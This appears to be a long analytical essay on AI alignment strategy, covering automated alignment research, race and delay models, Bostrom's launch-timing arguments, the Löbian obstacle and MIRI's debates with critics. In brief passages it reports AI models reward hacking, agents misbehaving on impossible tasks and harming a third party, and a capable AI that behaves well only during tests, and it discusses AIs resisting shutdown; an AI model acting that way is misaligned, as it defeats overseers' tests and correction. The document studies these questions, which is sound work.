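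A more general criticism had appeared in May, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive anyone. It focuses mainly on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much to infer from a good score on an honesty test about a future model that could do serious harm. Training an AI to satisfy human reviewers on such tasks removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice.

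Combining the results is another such task, because tests can fail together, like the seven hidden keys in MIRI's dialogue. If five tests each have an independent 10% chance of missing a dangerous model, the chance that all five miss it is one in 100,000. If there is also a 2% chance that one shared mistake makes all five useless, the chance that they all miss it rises to about 2%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to share more mistakes than human ones, because copies of a model have the same training and internal settings. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods and checked them for cheating, and another Claude model ran and judged the Petri audits.

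The danger grows if each generation of AI certifies the next. If each assessment independently has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%. In most sciences, later experiments expose earlier mistakes, but here the later experiment might be the release of a dangerous AI, so the agents would have to do these tasks well the first time.

Chen and colleagues largely accept this. They cite the argument as a reason for choosing failures that benchmarks can measure, and say that their results may not extend to research that is harder to supervise. The two sides therefore disagree about how much of alignment can be measured, and recent experience gives some support to the critics. When Anthropic reviewed cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, it reported that it had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its audits before release. It has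 since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules. An automated researcher could now use these tests to work on that failure, but they exist only because the failure has already happened.

A nonperson predicate would be a poor task for such agents. They could check that a candidate returns 1 for a detailed simulation of a human brain and 0 for a weather forecast, but nobody knows the right answers for the models in between. If the predicate returned 0 for one of those that was a person, the AI's predictions would be as accurate as before, and no benchmark would reveal the error.

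## What does waiting cost?

Researchers can ask AI models to help with alignment only because somebody has built the models. In 2008 people working on Friendly AI had nothing comparable to study, and some of their critics thought this was a good reason to start building. A project that waited for full understanding would learn slowly and might finish after a rival that had never worried about safety. Meanwhile, people would keep dying of diseases that a superhuman AI might cure.

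### Finishing second

In the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg argued that rivals would probably beat a project that solved Friendliness before building AGI, because he expected Friendliness to take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI would take to build. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness problems are AGI problems in which large parts of the solution space are "crossed out as unstable". Legg thought this made matters worse, because the Singularity Institute was one small group among many and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If it was unlikely to finish first, he argued, its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

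Legg wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", because it was probably the one that would matter. Most AI researchers he had asked thought worrying about AGI safety was "nuts", including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades, so he thought it might not be hard to do better than they would. Given the choice between a machine that would probably kill everyone and one that almost certainly would, he preferred the first.

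Yudkowsky replied that Friendly AI was a "sheer blank wall", equally high however little time anyone has to climb it. He had already written that nature does not grade on a curve, and he now added that researchers must put rivals and deadlines out of their minds before they can see what the problem requires. This may help them concentrate, but a rival could still finish first.

Vladimir Nesov answered Legg's point more directly. He argued that speed is worthless without a plan that might work, and that "safety is a very small target", so a design that narrowly misses it is as deadly as one made with no attempt at safety. A safety team brought in to improve somebody else's nearly finished AGI would therefore achieve nothing unless it solved the whole problem. If the team persuaded the owners to wait until it had done so, the owners would in effect have joined the Friendly AI side and left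 the race. If the team had a month and finished without a workable plan, Nesov saw no reason to describe its work as "maximizing chances of Friendliness".

Legg turned the slogan around, arguing that "Nature doesn't care if you're totally committed to FAI theory" if somebody else launches an AGI first. Nesov accepted this. Legg then asked for a concrete example of when it would be wrong to make the first powerful AGI safer, and Nesov answered that tinkering would not make it safer. Both wanted the first AGI to be safe, but they disagreed about whether half-finished safety research would make it any safer.

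### Learning by building

Ben Goertzel knew the Singularity Institute better than most of its critics. It helped fund his OpenCog project in 2008, and for a time he held the title of Director of Research there, although OpenCog was the only research he directed. In October 2010, in a post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he rejected what he called the "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably wipe out humanity.

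Goertzel had never seen a clear argument for this, so he put one together from conversations and online material:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence.
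- A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will probably produce an AI that disregards humans' right to exist.

He found the opening premise "reasonably plausible" and doubted the others. To him, human values seemed robust because they had changed over time and already took many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. He expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual.

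The historical point about values is weak, because humans made all of those changes themselves and made them slowly. Goertzel also admitted that he had no strong sense of how likely an apparently friendly AGI's takeoff was to end well. He would stop only if there were evidence that disaster was likely, whereas Yudkowsky wanted evidence of safety before continuing.

Goertzel's case against waiting for a proof was better. Any proof about a real machine would depend on current physics, which might change. It would need a mathematical definition of "Friendliness", which nobody had. He also suspected that any AGI able to run on affordable hardware would be partly unpredictable. If he was right, a project that waited for a proof would wait forever.

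Goertzel's alternative was to build early systems such as "artificial toddlers", scientists' helpers and robot butlers, study both their abilities and their ethics, and develop theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on to superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to protect people from dangerous technologies. He therefore rejected letting unresolved problems block research, but left open the possibility that they could block the launch of superhuman AI.

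Recent experience supports his view that experiments are valuable. Anthropic's automated researchers could reduce reward hacking because models that hack their rewards already existed, and nobody could have written the benchmarks in 2010. OpenAI also learned a lot about how its agents behave when a task is impossible, though Hugging Face bore some of the harm.

About two years after Goertzel's post, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala examined the Institute's strategy in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, on LessWrong. As they understood it, the Institute planned to develop a perfect theory and then turn it into a working AGI before anyone else built one. They thought the Institute led on theory because almost nobody else was working on it, but saw no reason to expect it to lead in building an AGI. A team willing to use imperfect rules of thumb would get there sooner. They also argued that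 even a "provably" Friendly AI would need the sort of safeguards that a messier system needs, because the theory would need practical compromises to run on a real computer and its proof might contain a mistake. They wanted the Institute to encourage work on those safeguards alongside the theory.

They preferred a strategy with a 40% chance of achieving 40% safety to one with a 10% chance of achieving complete safety. The first gives a 16% chance of survival (40% × 40%), compared with 10% for the second.

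Yudkowsky objected to the 40%, writing that he had seen many safety ideas whose inventors gave them about that chance of working, and that he knew the real chance was zero. He argued that people who are satisfied with 40% never examine the problem closely enough to find the flaw that makes failure almost certain. Fox and Sotala's preferred strategy loses its advantage if it really provides less than 25% safety, since 40% of 25% is 10%. But Yudkowsky's claim is hard to check, because he did not describe any of the failed ideas. Fox and Sotala had already warned that a "99%" based on intuition really means about 70%.

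One reader, a research assistant in cryptography, agreed with Yudkowsky and said that no professional in the field would promise perfect security. The reader also recalled a false theorem published in a major peer-reviewed journal. A student's attempt to implement it for a thesis revealed the mistake, which is fairly good evidence for learning by building.

### The lives lost to delay

Some commenters told Goertzel that building an AGI without proof of its safety was like committing the Holocaust. He replied that people who held back a beneficial AGI because of speculative worries were "killing my grandma". Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2000, citing the daily death toll as a reason to hurry.

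In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) calculated a much larger loss. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars. If an advanced civilisation could use their energy to run simulated human minds, every second of delay in settling the region would lose about 10^29 lives. If only biological humans count, with ten billion living around each star, the loss is still more than 10^13 lives a second.

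Bostrom put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that humans can cause lasts for years or decades. He estimated that cutting existential risk, the risk of extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. At that rate, a year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion. On this view, waiting does almost no harm unless it makes a catastrophe more likely, for instance by letting a careless rival win.

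This reasoning includes the lives of people who may never exist. On "person-affecting" views, those lives have no weight, and speed matters much more because new medicine has to arrive before the people now alive die. Bostrom (2026) explores the consequences of such views in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares launching a superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease.

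He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, the average would rise to about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy if the chance that it immediately kills everyone is below 97%, since even a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages 42 years. If people would live only another 60 years after a successful launch, the limit falls to 33%.

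The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, and it doesn't show how much risk people should accept. At a risk just below that level, everyone would almost certainly die, but the small chance of enormously long lives would still raise the average lifespan. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan or die at once, so some of his later calculations give less weight to extra years in an already long life. He also notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. The paper sets aside future generations, which dominated his argument in 2003. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who reads the paper as mostly favouring acceleration, called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

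In Bostrom's model, when safety research reduces the risk over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and research is slow. An earlier launch is better when progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

For many of the settings Bostrom tried, the best plan was to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He assumes that safety research will speed up sharply once researchers have the actual system to study. Progress is very rapid for weeks or months, stays fast for about another year, and then slows down again. This puts numbers on Legg's point about needing a concrete design. His result supports blocking a launch but not blocking research. However, the burst of progress is an assumption, and researchers could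 benefit from it only if the system stayed under control while they studied it, which a hard takeoff would leave them no time to do.

### How much research is enough?

Yvain2, another commenter under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, argued that an AI Yudkowsky built with his incomplete theory would already be more likely to be Friendly than one from a competitor who had never considered Friendliness. Yudkowsky should therefore continue his research only while he was confident he could still build an AI first. Yvain2 asked how much research, at minimum, he needed to do before going full speed ahead would have a better expected result than continuing.

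A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a rival has a steady chance of finishing first, at a rate of h a year, so that the chance of still being ahead after t years is e^(−ht). If the rival wins, the outcome is good with probability q. If the careful project launches in year t, its own chance of success is s(t) = 1 − e^(−kt), where k is the rate at which research reduces the risk. The overall chance of a good outcome is:

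V(t) = e^(−ht)s(t) + (1 − e^(−ht))q

Another year of research improves the careful project's AI but gives the rival another year to win. The two effects balance when (h + k)e^(−kt) = h(1 − q), so the best time to launch is:

t* = (1/k) ln[(h + k)/(h(1 − q))]

Suppose research removes about a tenth of the remaining risk each year (k = 0.1), and a careless rival has a 1% chance of success (q = 0.01). If the rival would take 100 years on average to launch (h = 0.01), the careful project should launch after about 24 years. If the rival would take ten years (h = 0.1), the careful project should launch after about 7. If the rival would take two years (h = 0.5), it should launch after about 1.9, when its chance of success is about 17%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a fast rival can justify launching an AI that will probably fail.

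Now suppose Nesov is right that safety research achieves nothing until it is complete. Let s be zero until year 20, when researchers understand everything, and 86% from then on, matching the gradual curve's value in year 20. The table gives the overall chance of a good outcome under each assumption.

| | h = 0.01 | h = 0.1 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best year to launch if safety improves gradually | 24 | 7 | 1.9 |
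| **Safety improves gradually** | | | |
| Launch in that year | 72% | 26% | 7% |
| Launch in year 20 | 71% | 13% | 1% |
| **Nothing works before year 20** | | | |
| Launch in the year that suits gradual improvement | 68% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Launch in year 20 | 71% | 13% | 1% |

If nothing works before year 20, launching earlier gains nothing, even in a race. The 0.5% and 0.6% come entirely from the chance that the rival wins and gets lucky. But waiting hardly helps against a strong rival either, because with h at 0.5, the chance of still being ahead in year 20 is about 1 in 22,000.

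Someone unsure which assumption is right can assign each a probability. With h at 0.1, waiting until year 20 is better than launching in year 7 only if the chance that nothing works before year 20 is above about 52%. With h at 0.5, waiting is better than launching after 1.9 years only if that chance is above about 94%. To justify waiting for a complete solution, a project with a stronger rival must therefore be more confident that partial solutions are useless.

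The model includes only the final outcome, but a person who hopes to live to see it can treat their own death as another hazard. If their risk of dying is one in 40 each year, Bostrom's average, the best time to launch under gradual improvement is after about 16 years, even with no rival.

Yudkowsky's reply to Yvain2 implied that h was fairly low. He thought that people above a certain level of intelligence and knowledge would notice the danger and stop, while people below it would waste their time on vague methods. His evidence was his own career, and he admitted that he was generalising from one example.

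A later commenter, William Quixote, pointed out that intelligent people can have different values and may be more willing to gamble with other people's lives. Institutions can also push decent people into risks they would not choose for themselves. Legg does not fit Yudkowsky's theory well, since he understood the argument, took the danger seriously and later co-founded DeepMind. By 2026 nobody had completed the theory Yudkowsky wanted, and AI companies had not waited for it.

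### Does partial safety exist?

The shape of s(t) depends on the original question of whether the unresolved problems are minor. If most of them are, s(t) rises gradually as each solution improves the odds a little. If even one is essential, the chance of success stays at zero until someone solves it.

The arguments that human values are fragile and that an AI's goals may drift as it rewrites itself both suggest a sudden jump between success and failure. Tim Tyler, however, warned that treating the matter as pass or fail could cause serious problems if partial success is possible. The commenter homunq expected researchers to build a series of gradually more intelligent AIs and to "stub our toe many times" before they could do anything fatal, which would let them learn from partial failures.

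Today's AI systems mostly fit the gradual picture. They have known faults, companies release them anyway, and people can usually repair the damage. But the early designers worried about an AI that nobody could correct, and experience with weaker systems provides little evidence about what would happen then.

The gradual curve can also apply when partial solutions are useless but nobody knows how many years a complete one will take. If researchers who have not yet found it have a steady chance of finding it each year, at the rate k, then the chance that they have found it by year t is 1 − e^(−kt), as before. A project that can't tell whether it has finished therefore faces the same choice as one whose AI becomes steadily safer.

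A project that can tell when its solution is complete does much better, because it can launch as soon as it is ready. With h and k both at 0.1, its overall chance of a good outcome is just over 50%, compared with 26% for a project that has to pick a date in advance. With h at 0.5, the chances are about 17% and 7%. This is a better defence of Nesov's position than the appeal to nature. He insisted on knowing why a plan would work, and in this model that knowledge is valuable even in a fast race. But this defence assumes that researchers can recognise a complete solution when they have one.

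Bostrom examines a less demanding version in his 2026 paper, replacing a fixed launch date with a policy that responds to safety tests. In his model, a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each test, and researchers test again each time they cut the risk by a fifth. The tests can expose a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. A system that starts at 20% would pass the first three about 59% of the time. The tests still improve the results, because the project can launch sooner after repeated passes and continue its research after failures. The model does not include a capable AI that behaves well only during tests, and such an AI would undermine the policy.

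### Slowing the rivals

Both sides have reason to want weaker competition. If h falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the best chance of a good outcome rises from 26% to 72% when safety improves gradually, and from 13% to 71% when nothing works before year 20. Both gains are much larger than any a project could get by choosing a better launch date.

The Institute could also help rivals build safer systems. Fox and Sotala suggested that it offer other AGI researchers theoretical insights for their safety work. If this raised q from 1% to 30%, with h still at 0.1, the overall chance would rise from 26% to 42%, and the best time to launch would move from 7 years to 10.5. But *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Selfish developers who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles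 than humanity should, and a safer design might tempt them to launch sooner.

In 2026 the idea of a collective slowdown moved from comment threads into public debate. A letter entitled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed about the pace and promised to match that commitment. In the model, evaluators might raise q, but h falls only if companies and countries actually slow down.

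ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and CBS News quoted President Trump saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Robin Hanson raised a more general objection in 2010, in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*. He expected machine intelligence to speed up economic growth suddenly and competition to produce creatures whose values differ from ours. But he thought that trying to prevent this through a world government would be riskier than letting it happen, and he was willing to accept some change in values, just as our values differ from our ancestors'.

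Bostrom lists more practical ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers, or into secret military programmes. An early pause that seemed pointless could make people unwilling to pause later, when it would do more good. If computers and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance explosively afterwards. Enforcing the pause could require a powerful system of control, and a temporary pause might become permanent.

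Several of these objections concern pauses that only some developers observe. With h at 0.1, a project that stops all work for five years while its rivals continue has a 39% chance of losing the race in that time. Short pauses are much less risky. A two-week pause by a single company adds only about a 2% chance of being overtaken, even with h at 0.5.

Governments and companies have so far agreed on little that would reduce h. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. A few days earlier, after a summit with China, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.

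*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* describes the philosopher Toby Ord as more hopeful about such talks than most. He believes the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence, because gradual progress would make the danger visible in existing systems. An agreement about AI that improves itself might be harder to reach quickly. While progress is steady, a company that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If progress suddenly accelerates, the first company to benefit could pull ahead by the equivalent of many years, which gives every competitor a stronger reason not to slow down.

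## Can a problem's importance be judged before it is solved?

A project that may run out of time has to choose which problems to work on first, so it has to judge their importance before it understands them. One early subproblem, how an AI can rewrite its own code many times and keep its original goals, has a long enough history to show how well people can make such judgments. MIRI studied a narrow version of it from 2012 onwards, outsiders disputed whether it mattered, and companies have since built capable AI systems without solving it.

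### Why an AI cannot prove that its equal is safe

An AI that rewrites itself is in effect building a successor. It cannot predict everything the successor will do, because a successor it could predict completely would be no smarter than itself. So it has to trust the successor on more general grounds, such as how the successor makes decisions.

In his 2013 post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky announced a draft paper about AIs that approve the construction of very similar AIs, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. He had done the research with Marcello Herreshoff, and they refined it with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop.

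Suppose an AI has to keep a reactor from overheating. It acts only after proving that the action is safe, using a formal system T, which consists of axioms and rules of proof that include ordinary arithmetic. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. The natural argument for approving it has three steps:

1. The successor will take an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action is safe.
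2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will be safe.

The AI can confirm the first step by reading the successor's code. But it cannot prove the second in T, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write ⊢ for "proves" and □φ for the statement that T proves φ. Löb's theorem is:

If T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ.

In words, if T can prove that φ would be true if T proved it, then T can already prove φ. The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself:

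1. A standard construction provides a ψ for which T ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).
2. Any proof of ψ would give a proof of □ψ → φ. It would also give a proof of □ψ, since T can check proofs, and the two together prove φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so T ⊢ □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption T ⊢ □φ → φ, so T ⊢ □ψ → φ.
4. By step 1, this is equivalent to ψ, so T ⊢ ψ.
5. T can check that proof too, so T ⊢ □ψ. With step 3, this gives T ⊢ φ.

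Let φ be "opening valve 7 is safe". To trust the successor with valve 7, the AI must prove that if T proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only if it can already prove φ. The same holds for every other action, so the AI would have to check in advance everything its successor might do, which it cannot do. The successor may be safe, but the AI cannot prove it by this argument. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. Requiring a safety proof for every modification does not help, because that requirement creates the difficulty.

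The AI could approve a weaker successor. If it uses T plus an axiom that T's proofs are reliable, it can trust a successor that uses plain T. But that successor can then trust only something weaker still, and an AI that starts with 100 layers of such axioms will have none left after 100 generations. Trusting successors too freely also fails. If each version trusts a later version to press an important button, every version may leave it to the next, and none will press it. The 2013 paper describes technical ways around the obstacle for some simple agents, but it leaves open how an AI that reasons with probabilities should judge changes to itself.

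### What later work resolved

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. An AI that only needs to be very confident in its successor avoids this particular problem, but Armstrong did not show that such an AI would preserve itself.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or refuted, and revises them as it computes further. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, set so that no trader with an efficient strategy can win without limit while risking only a limited sum. The algorithm treats its future probabilities as reliable before it has computed them. Even if it currently gives a statement a low probability, the probability it gives on the condition that it will later rate the statement above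 95% is, roughly speaking, at least 95%.

The algorithm also handles a sentence that says the algorithm will later assign that same sentence a probability below 50%. The sentence is true if the later probability is below 50% and false otherwise. If the later probability is assumed to be exactly 50%, the algorithm gives the sentence a very low probability, but if it is assumed to be only extremely close to 50%, the algorithm gives it about 50%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the paradox loses its force because the algorithm can access its future beliefs only with limited precision.

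This was real progress on how an agent can trust its own beliefs. But the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, its guarantees apply to the long run, and a successor with accurate beliefs may still pursue the wrong goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) studied goals directly. It concluded that self-modification is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges the future by its current goals. An agent that judged the future by whatever goals it would have then might give itself goals that are easy to achieve. The result identifies what designers would need to build, but not how to build it into a system that learns its own way of judging plans.

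In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) took up Armstrong's suggestion and proved some first results. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation. In one version, the agent chooses its whole plan at once. If outcomes depend only on outward behaviour, any plan that involves self-modification has an equivalent without it, so the agent never has a positive reason to change itself. The researchers found this unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything in a single calculation has no later decisions to trust.

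Their other version makes one decision at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a button twice and cannot remember its other choice. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for mixing them. If it believes there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red the other time, it will press red now, although pressing green both times would be better. It would then have a reason to rewrite itself. To prove that the agent won't modify itself, Demski and colleagues had to assume that it never fails to coordinate in this way, an assumption they called "bold and unjustifiable". They then tried narrower assumptions, such as that a modification can change only one choice and cannot trigger another modification. They expect such theorems to need much more work before anyone can draw significant practical advice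 from them.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, unsigned notes that build on their paper, allows the agent to be slightly wrong about its own future choices. Any error carries over to the final guarantee, so the agent may still fail to preserve itself unless the error shrinks towards zero as it learns.

### An obstacle that might not be one

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, met three people who doubted MIRI's strategy. They were Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science graduate student at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist there. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements and an edited, partly paraphrased transcript.

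According to the MIRI transcript, Steinhardt had assumed that researchers would have to overcome the Löbian obstacle before they could build a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky replied that it was "not a big obstacle to AI", and that he had chosen it because it was "crisp enough" for other people to work on. Steinhardt had heard him say this several times and had always taken "not a big obstacle" to mean a small one, but Yudkowsky meant that it might not be an obstacle at all. It might never come up in a future theory of AI, or somebody might find a very simple solution.

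So even the people closest to the problem used "not big" in two senses, and Yudkowsky did not claim that the problem was essential. He was more confident about broader claims. He thought the Löbian obstacle would probably turn out to be irrelevant, but that self-modification was less likely to be the wrong way to approach AI. He said his jaw would drop if someone told him that an intelligence explosion was the wrong thing to worry about.

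He studied the obstacle for a practical reason. He found it extremely hard to separate out any part of Friendly AI that others could work on, and he estimated that just stating this problem had been about half the work. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gives a similar reason for focusing on the design of reliable agents, which offered the largest number of "currently tractable research questions". Choosing problems this way makes sense for a small organisation trying to start a field, but how tractable a problem is doesn't show how important it is.

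Yudkowsky had a deeper argument for this kind of theory. He compared hoping to manage an AI with ad hoc fixes to building a theorem-prover without knowing how an ideal one would work with infinite computing power. If a problem remains even with unlimited computing power, faster machines will not remove it, so it must come from a lack of understanding. He wanted to know exactly which problem a practical design was meant to solve approximately.

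Steinhardt accepted the same test, but it led him to a different problem, which he had heard from Christiano. The problem is how an AI with unlimited computing power could acquire a goal that it is supposed to adopt but does not yet know. Steinhardt was "much more excited" about this than about the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky suggested a version in which the AI must learn a species' goals from its members' brains without gaining a reason to rewrite those brains, but he had nothing as crisp as the Löbian obstacle.

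They also disagreed about where most of the difficulty lay. Yudkowsky expected defining the AI's goals to be 10% of the work, and building the rest of the AI so that those goals survived self-improvement to be the other 90%. Steinhardt asked why goals should be more fragile than beliefs. Yudkowsky answered that with beliefs, "reality bites back". An AI that thinks things fall upwards will make bad predictions, which the healthy parts of the system can notice. But if an error changes 10% of its goals, nothing in the world contradicts the new ones, and the other 90% may not detect the change.

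Another exchange was about whether an important problem was also urgent. Yudkowsky wanted a design for an AI that pursues a goal but does not try to stop people from switching it off. Steinhardt agreed that the hard version of this problem was important, but thought it was too early to work on it because it depended on several other unsolved problems. He would look for a difficulty that blocked the solution and had few prerequisites of its own. Karnofsky would have postponed much more. He accepted that people would have to solve the philosophical problems, but thought they should do it in a laboratory where they could "poke your AI" and would have better tools than pure theory.

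### Dewey's review

In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a review of the research programme that the obstacle belonged to. The programme, which MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", aimed to produce a complete, principled account of how an AI should reason and make decisions. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, call it one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

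Dewey's organisation had spent over 100 hours trying to write down the case for the programme. The version he found most convincing was that people without a satisfying theory of reasoning would make many mistakes in designing an advanced AI, that even minor mistakes could be catastrophic, and that a theory would protect against mistakes they had not thought of. This version did not link any particular problem to any particular disaster.

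Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser at MIRI, largely accepted this summary, but he preferred to speak of mistakes that seem small early in the design and later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision by the designers of the C programming language, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security holes decades later. However, Soares did not expect an AGI's code to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought a serious flaw would most likely stop the system from working or make it misbehave so obviously that its developers would not deploy it. In 2004, Yudkowsky had described a much stricter standard, under which programmers would use only algorithms whose success they could explain.

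Dewey estimated a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other safety research. Taking other research into account, he lowered this to 10%. He knew of no case of anyone using such a complete theory to fix or improve a real AI system, and he expected early advanced AI to be hard to describe in MIRI's terms. Open Philanthropy had also asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review some of MIRI's papers, and they were mostly unenthusiastic. Dewey knew that this evidence could be misleading, because he believed MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up.

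He thought it more promising to train AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. Christiano argued that an AI needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. If it understands their wishes roughly correctly, it will ask them what to do and avoid manipulating them, and their answers will improve its understanding. On this view, many small errors in an AI's values would be minor because the AI would help to correct them, unless the designers got the underlying framework wrong.

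Christiano also advised researchers to begin with the subproblem that determines whether an approach works. Suppose an approach has two parts that each take a year to attempt, one with a 90% chance of success and the other with a 20% chance. Researchers who stop at the first failure will spend an average of 1.9 years if they start with the easy part and 1.2 years if they start with the hard part. The order doesn't change the 18% chance that the whole approach works. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentions a post about why its researchers and Christiano were pursuing different directions. If they were pursuing different approaches, his advice could lead each side to start with a different problem.

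Dewey still favoured supporting some of MIRI's work, because few others would do it and it might turn out to be more important than it looked. In *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a discussion of his review, a commenter quoted a related argument that research can be worthwhile because it relies on assumptions no other group is exploring. Both are reasons to fund work on a problem whose importance is uncertain, but not to halt other work until that problem is solved.

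### After the systems arrived

The AI systems of 2026 are mostly trained on large amounts of data, and none of the leading ones chooses its actions by proving them safe. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, would have changed itself only when it could prove the change was an improvement. More recent programs that edit their own code tend to keep the changes that score better in tests. Anthropic also used tests to judge the result when Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for a stronger model.

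The research programme did not produce the theory MIRI wanted. In 2020 MIRI reported that its research had progressed more slowly than it had hoped, and by 2024 it had turned towards policy and public communication. A reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* asked how confident MIRI was that an organisation built for foundational research could make a difference there. The slow progress was in MIRI's research generally, so it does not show that the Löbian obstacle held everything up.

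One interpretation is that the problem was always minor, because it arose from modeling an AI as a logician who accepts only proofs and disappeared when people built something else. Parts of the 2013 conversation support this. Steinhardt and Amodei found it fairly plausible that somebody would build a system that understood English and simply answered questions. Yudkowsky thought a version without goals would take 50 years longer than Friendly AI. About ten years later, companies were selling language models that answered questions in English. It is debatable whether these models are free of goals, and companies now also use them as agents. Yudkowsky also said of neural networks that "they lost, right?", and Steinhardt replied that they were "the hottest thing around".

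The other interpretation is that the consequences have not appeared yet. MIRI was worried about an AI that repeatedly changes itself when nobody can check the result. People still test new models and can discard bad ones. If AIs take over that checking, they will need some reason to trust their successors, and tests may not provide it when the successor is smarter or faces new circumstances. Demski and colleagues add that people need to know when they can justifiably trust an AI's decisions, and that this is perhaps even more important than trust between AIs.

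The success of trained systems does little to settle this, because it was to be expected under both interpretations. Muehlhauser said in 2013 that the quickest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", and that people who cared about safety would build something different. Someone who thought the two interpretations equally likely beforehand should still think so after such a system arrives. Its arrival counts only against the idea that nobody could build capable AI without solving the problem, which MIRI did not claim.

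The two interpretations are also partly about different problems. The narrow Löbian obstacle looks minor, since an AI that reasons with probabilities avoids it, but the broader question of how an AI can trust a more capable successor is still open.

### Seven tests

The people in this dispute used several tests to decide which problems deserved attention. Few presented their tests as formal rules, but each test can be applied to the narrow Löbian obstacle.

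| Test | Result for the Löbian obstacle | Where the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| Would it remain with unlimited computing power? (Yudkowsky) | Yes | It can select puzzles that no practical design will meet, and it misses problems caused by limited computing power |
| Can people state it crisply and make progress on it? (MIRI) | Yes | It measures ease, not importance |
| Would every solution have to deal with it? (Steinhardt) | No | Nobody can list every possible solution in advance |
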